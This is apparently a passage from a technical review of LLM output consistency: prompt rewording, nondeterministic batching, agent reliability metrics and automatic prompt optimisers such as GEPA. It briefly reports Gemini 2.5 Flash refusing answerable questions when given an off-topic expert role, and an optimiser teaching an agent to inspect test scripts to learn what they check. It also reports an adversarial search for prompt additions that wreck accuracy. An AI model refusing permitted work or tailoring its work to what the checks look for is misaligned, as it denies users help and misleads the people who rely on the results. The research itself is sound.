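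A reply the software can't read is less dangerous than a wrong refund, because the software can detect the problem and try again or pass the email to staff. It becomes dangerous if the software substitutes a default, such as treating a missing decision as a refusal. Providers offer settings that restrict the model to tokens that fit a required format, which Mehta recommends but did not test. These settings can ensure that the reply has an amount field, but the amount may still be wrong.

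*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports errors in both output format and diagnosis. One case describes a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. With the original prompt, the model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and used the required JSON fields. When some words were replaced, it gave the same diagnosis but renamed the "answer" field "My answer is". When the sentences were restructured, it got the fields wrong and changed the diagnosis to pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs).

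The average effects are much smaller. On 100 questions from medical exams, the share of valid responses fell from 98–99% with the original prompts to about 96% with replaced words and 93–95% with restructured sentences. Alkaeed nevertheless writes in the summary that models "often break down" when the sentence structure changes. The five models tested are also old, and include GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The study provides better evidence that the two kinds of error can occur separately than that current models often make either of them.

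### Newer models

Many of these experiments used small open models, so their results may not fully apply to stronger ones. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that the sensitivity persists in a different form. Later models may not need carefully chosen examples, but phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools can still affect their responses.

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 alongside open models. For each type of prompt change, the table shows how many points accuracy fell from the original prompt to the most harmful change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

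| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Stray characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Stray characters no longer had much effect on the two closed models, but they lowered the small Llama model's score by more than 20 points. Typing errors and broken words still lowered the scores of all three. The typing errors matter for the shop because they come from customers' emails, which the developer can't correct as easily as the template.

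GPT-5's losses may overstate the problem, since the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. Paraphrasing may look safer than it is because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's tidy rewording may make a question easier to answer. Across all the models, a single type of change altered their ranking in 63% of cases, so a developer who picks a model for its narrow lead on a benchmark may be relying on how the prompts happened to be worded.

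There is little evidence on the models of late 2026. *AlienBench* (2026) prompts models to describe a creature from another planet and scores the structural novelty of the result. Across the original prompt and five rewordings, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 3.8 and 6.6, and GPT-6 Astra between 2.1 and 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score with the original wording but came third with two of the rewordings. Each model gave only ten responses per rewording, so chance may explain some of these differences. The wordings also differ in content. In one, the creature "evolved" on its planet, which could reasonably lead a model to describe something different.

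*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that rewording prompts made no statistically reliable difference to how often any of the four models tested put a particular subject first when making a decision. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and 262 of the rewrites passed checks by two other models. The paper cautions that other rewordings might have an effect. Its measures are rates over the whole set of prompts, so opposite changes on individual prompts could have cancelled out.

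The two results are compatible. Careful paraphrases of a prompt that asks for a choice between set options may not change how often the model picks each option overall, while looser rewordings of a creative task change what the model writes. Refund decisions are closer to the first case, but neither test measured how many individual decisions changed.

### Popular prompting advice

People who write prompts often advise each other to be polite, give the model an expert role, or tell it to think step by step. Unlike a change of colons, these phrases are meant to make a difference. Researchers at the Wharton School tested several of them by repeating each question many times.

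Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each question in GPQA Diamond 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". On single questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by up to 60 points, sometimes in favour of the polite wording and sometimes in favour of the command. Over the whole set the differences cancelled out. The researchers picked out the largest gaps after seeing the results, which usually exaggerates an effect. But if the 100 runs of each wording are independent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 20 points, so some of these differences must be real. As in the human check and Sadrieh's thesis, a wording helped on some questions and hurt on others.

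Removing the instruction on how to format the answer lowered accuracy overall. Unlike "please", that instruction gives the model information it can use.

Telling a model to think step by step is the best-supported of the three pieces of advice, but only for some tasks. *To CoT or not to CoT?* reviews more than 100 papers and adds tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. The instruction helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

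Telling a model to think step by step also helps less if the model already reasons before it answers. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the instruction raised average accuracy by 13.5% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% on Claude Sonnet 3.5, neither of which had built-in reasoning. The gains were about 3% on the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 3.3% worse. The instruction also made reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer to reply. Even the larger gains overstate the benefit, because the comparison prompt told the model to answer without any explanation, and many models work through a problem without being asked.

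The instruction could also make a model less dependable. The researchers asked each question 25 times and measured the share of questions the model got right every time. With the instruction, that share fell by 17.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, because the model sometimes failed on easy questions, and rose by 10.1% on Sonnet 3.5. For a shop that wants to treat every customer the same way, this figure matters as well as the average.

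Giving models expert roles did little for their accuracy. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave six models prompts such as "You are a world-class physics expert" and tested them on GPQA Diamond and 300 questions from a harder version of MMLU. No expert role reliably improved any model on GPQA Diamond, even when the expertise matched the question. On the MMLU questions, five of the six models showed no significant improvement. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by 8.9 points with an engineering role, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve, so Basil and colleagues attributed the gain to a quirk of 2.0 Flash. Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on GPQA Diamond when told it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up. A few results like this will occur by chance across dozens of comparisons.

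Roles can also do harm. Telling a model that it was a layperson or a toddler often lowered its accuracy. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the role of an expert in a different subject from the question's, it refused to answer about 10 times in 25, usually citing a lack of expertise. A refund system told that it is "an expert in kitchen appliances" might likewise refuse to handle an email about a coat.

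OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all recommended giving the model a persona in their prompting guidance. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers behind the Wharton tests, said in *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* (Knowledge at Wharton) that personas matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out. Personas may still help set the tone of a reply, which the tests did not measure. The tests also used exam questions and models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about how a current model would handle a refund policy.

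Specific wording has better support from experiments. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, had one model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions and another grade the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had less variation in scores between their variants. Those with less variation tended to use precise terms and state exactly what to do, as in "Validate function parameters" instead of "Check the inputs". When the researchers rewrote instructions in this way, variation in scores fell by 40.7% on a code-writing task, and average quality stayed the same or improved.

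Xie and colleagues call the link between quality and stability a scaling law, which is too strong. Scores can't exceed 100, so an instruction that averages 95 has little room to vary. Some of the variants also added irrelevant background or deliberate vagueness, and a model may reasonably respond differently to a vaguer request. The rewriting experiment is more persuasive because the researchers changed the instructions and measured the effect. In the refund prompt, the equivalent change would replace "check that the request is reasonable" with "compare the purchase date with the 30-day limit". This probably helps because it changes the meaning of the instruction, so the model no longer has to interpret "reasonable". Some researchers have automated the search for such improvements with a program that proposes new prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

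## Experiments that send the same request many times

The shop could send the email about the cracked kettle to its decision call ten times with exactly the same prompt and get eight refunds and two refusals. Researchers repeat requests this way to measure consistency and find out where the variation comes from.

### Random sampling

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. If a token has the score y and the temperature is T, its probability is e^(y/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose the only candidates are "approve", with a score of 2, and "refuse", with a score of 1. The software draws "approve" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and more than 99.9% at 0.1. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software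 takes the token with the highest score instead.

Some services also accept a seed, a number that starts the random-number generator, so that the same seed produces the same draws. On a shared server, the model often computes different scores for the same request, so its output can vary even at temperature zero or with a fixed seed.

### Rounding and batches

Rounding makes a total depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

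A common explanation for varying replies is that graphics chips do many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, rejected it in September 2025 in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. As Willison (2025) reports on his blog, the company found that a language model usually has no additions whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. It blamed the varying load on the server, which works as follows:

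1. Requests from many customers arrive together, and the server processes them as a batch to save time.
2. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. The software divides up long sums differently for different batch sizes, because the fastest method changes.
4. The new order of addition changes the rounding, and with it the last digits of the token scores.
5. A near-tie between two tokens can then go the other way, and the rest of the reply can diverge, because the model reads what it has already written before it chooses the next token.

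Ordinary processors and Google's TPU chips have the same problem.

The company sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. According to Chugh, in *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, all 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 continued one way and eight another. The replies split further after that. The engineers then replaced the routines for the main calculations with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. After this change, all 1,000 replies matched, according to course slides from UNC Charlotte.

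Developers of software for running open models have since adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that produced only one distinct output in every test of 50 trials, while the normal mode produced up to 18. A shop that ran an open model on its own server could switch this mode on, but only the provider can do so for a closed model.

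Temperature zero therefore guarantees only that the software takes the most probable token, and the batch can change which token that is. A seed has a similar weakness because it fixes the random draw but not the probabilities. If "approve" has a probability of 50.1% in one batch and 49.9% in another, a draw of 50.0% produces an approval in the first batch and a refusal in the second.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts across several chips, batch sizes and models. They were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This follows from the formula that converts scores to probabilities. If a token has probability p and its score rises by a small amount d, its probability rises by about p(1 − p)d, which is 0.25d when p is 0.5 but only 0.01d when p is 0.99. Long replies are more likely to vary because they contain more tokens that might change.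 In the refund system, a clear-cut email should usually get the same decision each time, but a borderline one may not.

### Ten runs at temperature zero

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral-8x7B on eight multiple-choice tasks. They ran each task ten times with temperature zero and a fixed seed, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave repeatable accuracy on every task.

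The final answers varied less between runs than the text around them. On a logic task with worked examples, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions, but it wrote exactly the same text for only 36.8%. On college mathematics, its answer stayed the same for half of the questions, while the text varied on every question. It got 44 of the 100 mathematics questions right every time, 12 wrong every time, and the other 44 right in only some runs.

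Atil and colleagues also report a gap of up to 70% between best and worst possible performance. Both scores combine ten runs. The best possible score counts a question as correct if any run got it right, and the worst possible score counts it only if all ten did. The widest gap, from 75% to 3%, came from Mixtral on college mathematics. Its median accuracy there was 31.5%, and guessing among four options would give 25%, so the gap mostly reflects answers little better than chance. GPT-4o's gap, from 88% to 44%, is more worrying because its median was 69%.

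The researchers could only speculate about the cause, but two of their findings fit the later account of batching. When they ran the smaller Llama model on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic. A privately fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also gave more consistent output than the public one, perhaps because no other customers' requests shared its batches.

Longer replies tended to have less stable answers, and Atil and colleagues suggest that businesses might limit reply length. The correlation only weakly supports that advice, because hard questions tend to produce both long replies and unstable answers. A limit may also cut off reasoning the model needs.

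### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If a model succeeds with probability p on each of k independent runs, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k and every time with probability p^k. Benchmarks usually call these pass@k and pass^k. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, builds on pass^k, which comes from the airline benchmark τ-bench, to test agents under repeated runs and deliberate faults. The two measures separate quickly over five runs:

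| Success rate per run | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 95% | more than 99.99% | 77% |
| 99% | more than 99.99% | 95% |

A programmer with a good set of tests can generate five versions of a function and keep one that passes, so it may be enough for the model to succeed at least once. The shop has no such test and decides whether to pay based on a single run, so it needs the model to have a high chance of succeeding every time.

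The table assumes that every task has the same success rate. If a model instead always solved 80% of tasks and never solved the rest, both measures would equal 80%. The gap between them therefore shows how much of the failure varies from run to run. GPT-4o's mathematics results fall between these extremes. It got 44% of the questions right in all ten runs, compared with the roughly 2% expected if it had a 69% chance on every question.

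### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues extended repeated runs to agents, which use tools over many steps. They used the 26 airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling. Each agent attempted each task five times. The 15 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers scored four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics, each from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

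| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether runs use a similar mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
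| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to field names and data formats |
| | Prompts | The same ratio after paraphrasing the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
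| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

Outcome consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task that an agent solves in 8 of 10 runs scores 0.36, one that it solves in 5 of 10 scores 0, and one that it never solves scores 1.

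An agent can therefore be very consistent and still fail most tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent solved 12.9% of the tasks and scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same score as agents that solved 68.5%, 73.3% and 79.2%. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency has to be read alongside accuracy.

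An earlier version of the study calculated this metric incorrectly. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the old formula gave zero to every task whose runs were not unanimous, so four successes in five scored the same as an even split. The corrected formula has a smaller problem: it gives agents scores that are too high when there are few runs. For a task with a true success rate of p, the expected score over k runs is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/k. Over five runs, a task with a true success rate of 80% will average 0.49, and one with a rate of 50% will average 0.20. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

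### What the agents did

Outcome consistency, averaged over the two benchmarks, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 79.5% of the airline tasks and scored 0.829 for consistency. An agent would score roughly the same if its runs were unanimous on 19 of the 26 tasks and split four to one on the other seven. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the older GPT-5.2 solved 60.3% and scored 0.795. Accuracy rose by about 19 points between the two models, but a single task going from a three-to-two split to unanimity would be enough to explain the rise in consistency.

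Google's models improved more. On GAIA, Princeton's *Provider* page lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.5% accuracy and 0.73 outcome consistency, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.2% and 0.83. On the airline tasks, consistency rose from 0.66 to 0.79. The conclusion that consistency has hardly improved therefore averages over companies whose models improved by different amounts. Some of the Gemini gain may come from higher accuracy, because an agent that solves nearly every task will rarely get different outcomes on the same task.

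Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions on each run but take them in a different order. That makes it harder for an auditor to check, for example, that an agent always verifies a customer's identity before opening the account. Compute use also varied a lot, especially on GAIA, so costs are hard to budget.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. Another possibility is that weak models reliably fail at the hardest tasks, which the formula counts as consistency.

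To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing. On the airline tasks, most models' ratings were no better than chance at indicating which results to trust, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly well. With most of these models, a shop that sent low-confidence decisions to staff would be choosing them more or less at random.

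GPT-5.5's safety score shows how the last two metrics combine. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of airline tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 per violation. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 0.04, and so a safety score of 0.96. GPT-4o judged the violations, so these figures also depend on its accuracy.

The reasoning models kept their default settings, so their results may vary because of random sampling as well as rounding. The live web can also change between runs of a GAIA task. The study is therefore good evidence of how much agents vary in use, but weaker evidence of what causes the variation.

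### Averaging, voting and retries

Averaging several runs gives a better estimate of a prompt's performance than a single run does. If the runs vary independently, averaging four of them halves the random error. Atil and colleagues also recommend reporting the highest and lowest results, because accuracy over 20 runs did not follow a bell curve. But each customer still receives the result of a single run, and repeating the same 100 test emails doesn't show how the prompt performs on other emails.

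Voting changes the outcome only in favour of the model's most common answer. On a yes/no decision, taking the majority of five independent runs raises an 80% success rate to 94% and lowers a 20% success rate to 6%. Outcome consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.78 in both cases, even though the customer with the 20% rate is worse off. Voting also needs answers that software can compare, such as "pay" or "refuse", so it doesn't work for five differently worded letters.

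Rabanser and colleagues distinguish transient errors, which a retry can correct, from persistent ones, which reflect a systematic blind spot. If a fifth of replies are unreadable and each attempt is independent, three attempts leave 0.8% of emails without a readable reply. But a readable reply with a wrong amount does not trigger a retry. Retrying after a timeout can also pay a customer twice, if the first payment went through but the confirmation was lost.

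*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a business need not make every model call repeatable, as long as the variation doesn't affect important records. The shop could let the wording of its replies vary but use ordinary code to take the refund amount from the order database, and store one decision per order. The kettle's owner would then get the same decision however often he wrote. Another customer whose identical kettle had the same crack might still get a different decision, because the model would decide that order in a separate run.

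## Experiments that search for better prompts automatically

A developer who improves the refund prompt by hand reads some of the model's wrong decisions, changes the wording and tests it again. Automatic prompt optimisation leaves this work to a program. The program only has to send prompts and read replies, so black-box access is enough, but the developer must supply example emails with known correct decisions. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. For the refund system it would go like this:

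1. The developer divides the emails into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. The program runs the current prompt on the training set and collects the emails the model got wrong.
3. It sends the prompt and these failures to a language model, which writes several revised prompts.
4. It scores each revision on the validation set and keeps the best.
5. After a few rounds of steps 2 to 4, it scores the final prompt once on the test set.

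Only the test score fairly estimates how the prompt will do on new emails, because the program used the other emails to write or choose the prompt.

*AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) traces how these methods developed. In OPRO, an early method, a language model was given its previous prompts with their scores and asked for a better one. ProTeGi added written criticism of the errors, which its developers compared to a gradient, the calculation used in training to determine which way to adjust a model's weights. EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder mutated prompts, an idea borrowed from evolution. MIPROv2 handles systems with several prompts and uses a statistical model to choose instructions and worked examples together.

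Textual feedback is only loosely comparable to a gradient. In one experiment, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) compared accepting every revision with accepting only those that passed a validation check. The check helped significantly when the program had five revisions to choose from, but not when it had one. The benefit seems to come from trying more prompts rather than from rejecting bad ones.

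### How GEPA works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimiser that several later studies build on. It works on a whole chain, in which each call is a module with its own prompt. A candidate is a full set of prompts for the chain. A run is one pass of the chain over one example, including the scoring. GEPA repeats these steps:

1. It picks a candidate from a pool, which at first contains only the developer's own prompts.
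2. It runs the candidate on three training examples and records what each module received and wrote, along with the score and any written feedback, such as an error message.
3. It gives one module's prompt and these records to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. The modules take turns.
4. It runs the new candidate on the same three examples and discards it if the score has not improved.
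5. Otherwise it scores the candidate on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget of runs is spent, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

The written feedback matters because the rewriting model can learn more from a comment such as "the decision ignored the 30-day limit" than from a score of zero. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tested this on an agent that uses GPT-5.4 to search documents and write reports with citations. The agent's score on new questions rose by 0.075 on a 0-to-1 scale when the rewriting model saw comments on each aspect of the citations, but fell by 0.021 when it saw only a total score. Each figure is an average of only two prompt searches.

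The choice in step 1 affects whether the search gets stuck. A program that always revised the candidate with the highest average could use its whole budget on small changes to one prompt. GEPA instead records which candidates do best on each validation example. It drops any candidate if another is at least as good on every example and better on some. The remaining candidates form a Pareto frontier, and GEPA picks one of them at random, favouring those that lead on many examples. A refund prompt that gets only 70% of emails right would stay in the set if it were the only one that handled foreign currency correctly. Agrawal and colleagues compared selection rules on four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B. The Pareto rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, against 6.1 for always revising the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the best four.

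GEPA can also merge candidates. Suppose one line of revisions improved the shop's extraction prompt, and another line from the same ancestor improved its decision prompt. If the resulting candidates both score at least as well as the ancestor, GEPA can combine the two improved prompts in a new candidate.

### What GEPA achieved

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks. Two require finding information across several Wikipedia articles, two cover mathematics, one tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its output, and one tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without leaking personal details. The table shows average test scores. Trace and TextGrad are other optimisers that use written feedback. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights instead of the prompts.

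| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| Trace | – | 56.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | – | 59.1 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | – |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.4 | 66.4 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs on each benchmark. Agrawal and colleagues state that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer, but that figure counts only the runs before the best prompt appeared. On the instruction-following benchmark, the best prompt appeared after 678 of 3,593 runs, and nobody could have known then that the remaining runs would not find a better one. GEPA's full budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 runs and averaged 3,936, about a sixth of GRPO's. The GEPA searches on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total.

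Some of the gains are more certain than others. On HotpotQA, one of the Wikipedia benchmarks, GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 38% to 69% on 300 test questions, far more than chance could explain. On the AIME-2025 mathematics benchmark, its score rose from 49% to 59%, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain equals three. Merging lowered Qwen3 8B's score on the instruction benchmark to 28%, below the 37% it got with the original prompts. Each method has one score per benchmark, with no estimate of how much that score would vary if the search were repeated.

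The original prompts were also very short. In HotpotQA, the prompt for the second document search was a single line naming the input and output fields, so a developer might have got part of the gain by explaining the task. Lumer and colleagues tested a similar idea by removing everything specific to the training questions from an optimised prompt and keeping only general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation. This version achieved 57% of the gain, though the estimate is rough because the test had only 100 questions. GEPA had found those rules, however, and a developer writing the prompt by hand would still have had to find them.

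Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse to find harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would lower accuracy. They found a prompt with trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The model had begun to copy the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. A developer could use such a search to look for weaknesses that testing a few hand-written variants would miss.

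### A second round with new tasks

A shop needs to revise its prompts more than once, because new products and policies bring new errors. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested whether gains survive repeated revision. It used hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which an agent solves by typing commands into a computer terminal, and started every optimiser from the same GPT-5.5 agent. In the first round, each optimiser had 200 runs to improve the agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then tested the agent on those 12 tasks and ten new ones. In the second round, each optimiser had another 200 runs on all 22 tasks.

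Researchers at RELAI compared three optimisers, including the company's own, RELAI-VCL. GEPA could change only the prompt, because a version that also edited code produced no valid candidate. Meta Harness used a coding agent to edit the harness. RELAI-VCL could edit prompts, tools and code, and rejected any change that broke a task the agent could already solve.

Each agent attempted every task twice, and the table shows the number of successful attempts. The column for new tasks is the total for all 22 tasks minus the first-round successes. For RELAI-VCL, it matches the 65% that Wang and colleagues report.

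| Agent | 12 tasks, after round 1 | 10 new tasks, before round 2 | All 22 tasks, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 (no second round) |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | 34 of 44 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that GEPA transferred worse than no optimisation. Over all 22 tasks, 24 attempts succeeded with GEPA and 25 without optimisation. On the new tasks alone, the difference was three attempts out of 20, which could easily be chance.

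GEPA's prompt is better evidence of overfitting, which means learning the details of the training examples instead of something general. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and to 195 in the second. The first round added lessons listed under the names of three training tasks. One lesson gave the usual location of the web page that the task's test would request, which doesn't help an agent with an unrelated task such as assembling DNA sequences.

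GEPA encourages this by instructing the rewriting model to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt. That makes sense for a benchmark with hundreds of similar questions, where a fact learned from one may help with another. But the Terminal-Bench tasks have little in common, and the first round had only 12. Refund emails are more alike, so GEPA would probably suit the shop better than this experiment suggests.

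RELAI-VCL had the highest score after both rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that its rule against breaking solved tasks also filtered out narrow fixes, but the experiment can't confirm this because RELAI-VCL could also edit parts of the system that GEPA could not. On the new tasks, Meta Harness, which has no such rule, did slightly better. RELAI-VCL also taught the agent to look for test scripts and work out what they would check, which helps on Terminal-Bench but not in a job without a test script.

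Every candidate that Meta Harness produced in the second round did worse than the agent it started with, yet one of them became the final version. A developer can avoid this by including the old prompt among the candidates when choosing the final version.

Lumer and colleagues also found that training questions and their answers made up nearly half the words in GEPA's winning prompt. The copied answers didn't help even on those questions, where the score rose by 0.090, about the same as the 0.079 on 500 test questions about other topics. The score had risen by 0.202 on the 24 validation questions, but the copied answers can't explain this larger gain because the validation questions shared no topics with the training set. Lumer and colleagues attribute it mostly to luck in a small sample.

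### How luck looks like improvement

Suppose an optimiser tries 16 refund prompts, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each on 25 emails. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25), or 8 percentage points. The highest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will appear to be about 94% accurate, a false gain of 14 points. With 400 emails, the standard deviation is 2 points and the false gain is about 3.5. The false gain is smaller if the prompts tend to fail on the same emails, because their scores then differ less.

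Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it by running GEPA with a small Qwen model and then scoring the chosen prompts on 600 examples that the search had not used. With 16 validation examples, the average gains over five searches were:

| Task | Gain on validation examples | Gain on unused examples |
|---|---|---|
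| Classifying general questions | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Classifying bank customers' queries | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| School mathematics | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

Almost all of the apparent gain on the bank queries, which are the most similar to the shop's emails, was false. With 256 validation examples, the two measures differed by at most three points.

The larger validation set did not help GEPA find better prompts, though. Scoring a candidate on 256 examples takes 16 times as many evaluations as scoring it on 16, so GEPA could try far fewer candidates. MIPROv2 tried much the same prompts either way, and its real gain on the general questions rose from 5.8 points to 11.4 with the larger set. A team with a small budget can reasonably run GEPA on a small validation set, as long as it doesn't trust the resulting validation score.

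To avoid exaggerating the gain from a search, Hu and Tang propose scoring the first and last prompts on examples kept out of the search. In their own simpler search loops, using 64 such examples removed the exaggeration on average and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Confirming a gain of only a few points would take several hundred examples.

GEPA first filters revised prompts by comparing each with its predecessor on three examples. Chen and colleagues examined 458 revised prompts that had passed this filter in searches with GEPA and several variants. On the full validation set, 233 (51%) were better than their predecessors, 171 were worse and 54 were the same. Passing the filter was therefore weak evidence that a prompt had improved.

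### What further checks would reveal

Held-out examples show whether a gain is real, as long as the search never uses them. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that deliberately leaking test examples into the feedback raised accuracy from 73.4% to 95.3%. The shop should also keep each customer's emails in the same set, as Lumer and colleagues did with each topic.

It is easier for an optimised prompt to handle new emails of the same kind than new kinds of email. *TextReg* (2026) warns that such a prompt can do well on unused examples from its original source but get worse on related tasks. If the shop started selling gift cards, it would need to test the prompt on emails about them.

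Repeating a search with different random choices shows how much its result depends on luck. Lumer and colleagues ran three searches and got gains of 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112 on the test questions, so their improvement is fairly dependable. Chen and colleagues got less consistent results with their own method, AdaGEPA, which replaces at most one of GEPA's three training examples with one that targets a known weakness. On a dialogue task, AdaGEPA finished 2.5 points ahead of GEPA on the validation set over five pairs of searches. Over ten new pairs, the lead disappeared, although AdaGEPA still found good prompts earlier.

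Testing a prompt on a second model can show whether it explains the task or compensates for the first model's quirks. Evidence on whether optimised prompts transfer between models is mixed. Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt moved to another model raised average accuracy in 31 of 49 cases and lowered it in 16. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a grammar-correction prompt optimised for Gemini cut Qwen3 8B's score from 50.7 to 23.6. A prompt that fails on a second model may still be the best one for the first, but it is likely to cause trouble when the provider retires that model.

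### Optimising for stability

An optimiser improves only what its score measures. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, added stability to the score. Their program writes paraphrases of each candidate prompt and measures the flip rate, the share of answers that change when a paraphrase replaces the original. It then looks for the prompt with the highest value of

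J = 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate.

A prompt with 80% accuracy and a 10% flip rate scores 0.35, as does one with 75% accuracy and a 5% flip rate. The language model that proposes new prompts receives the wrong answers and the unstable ones.

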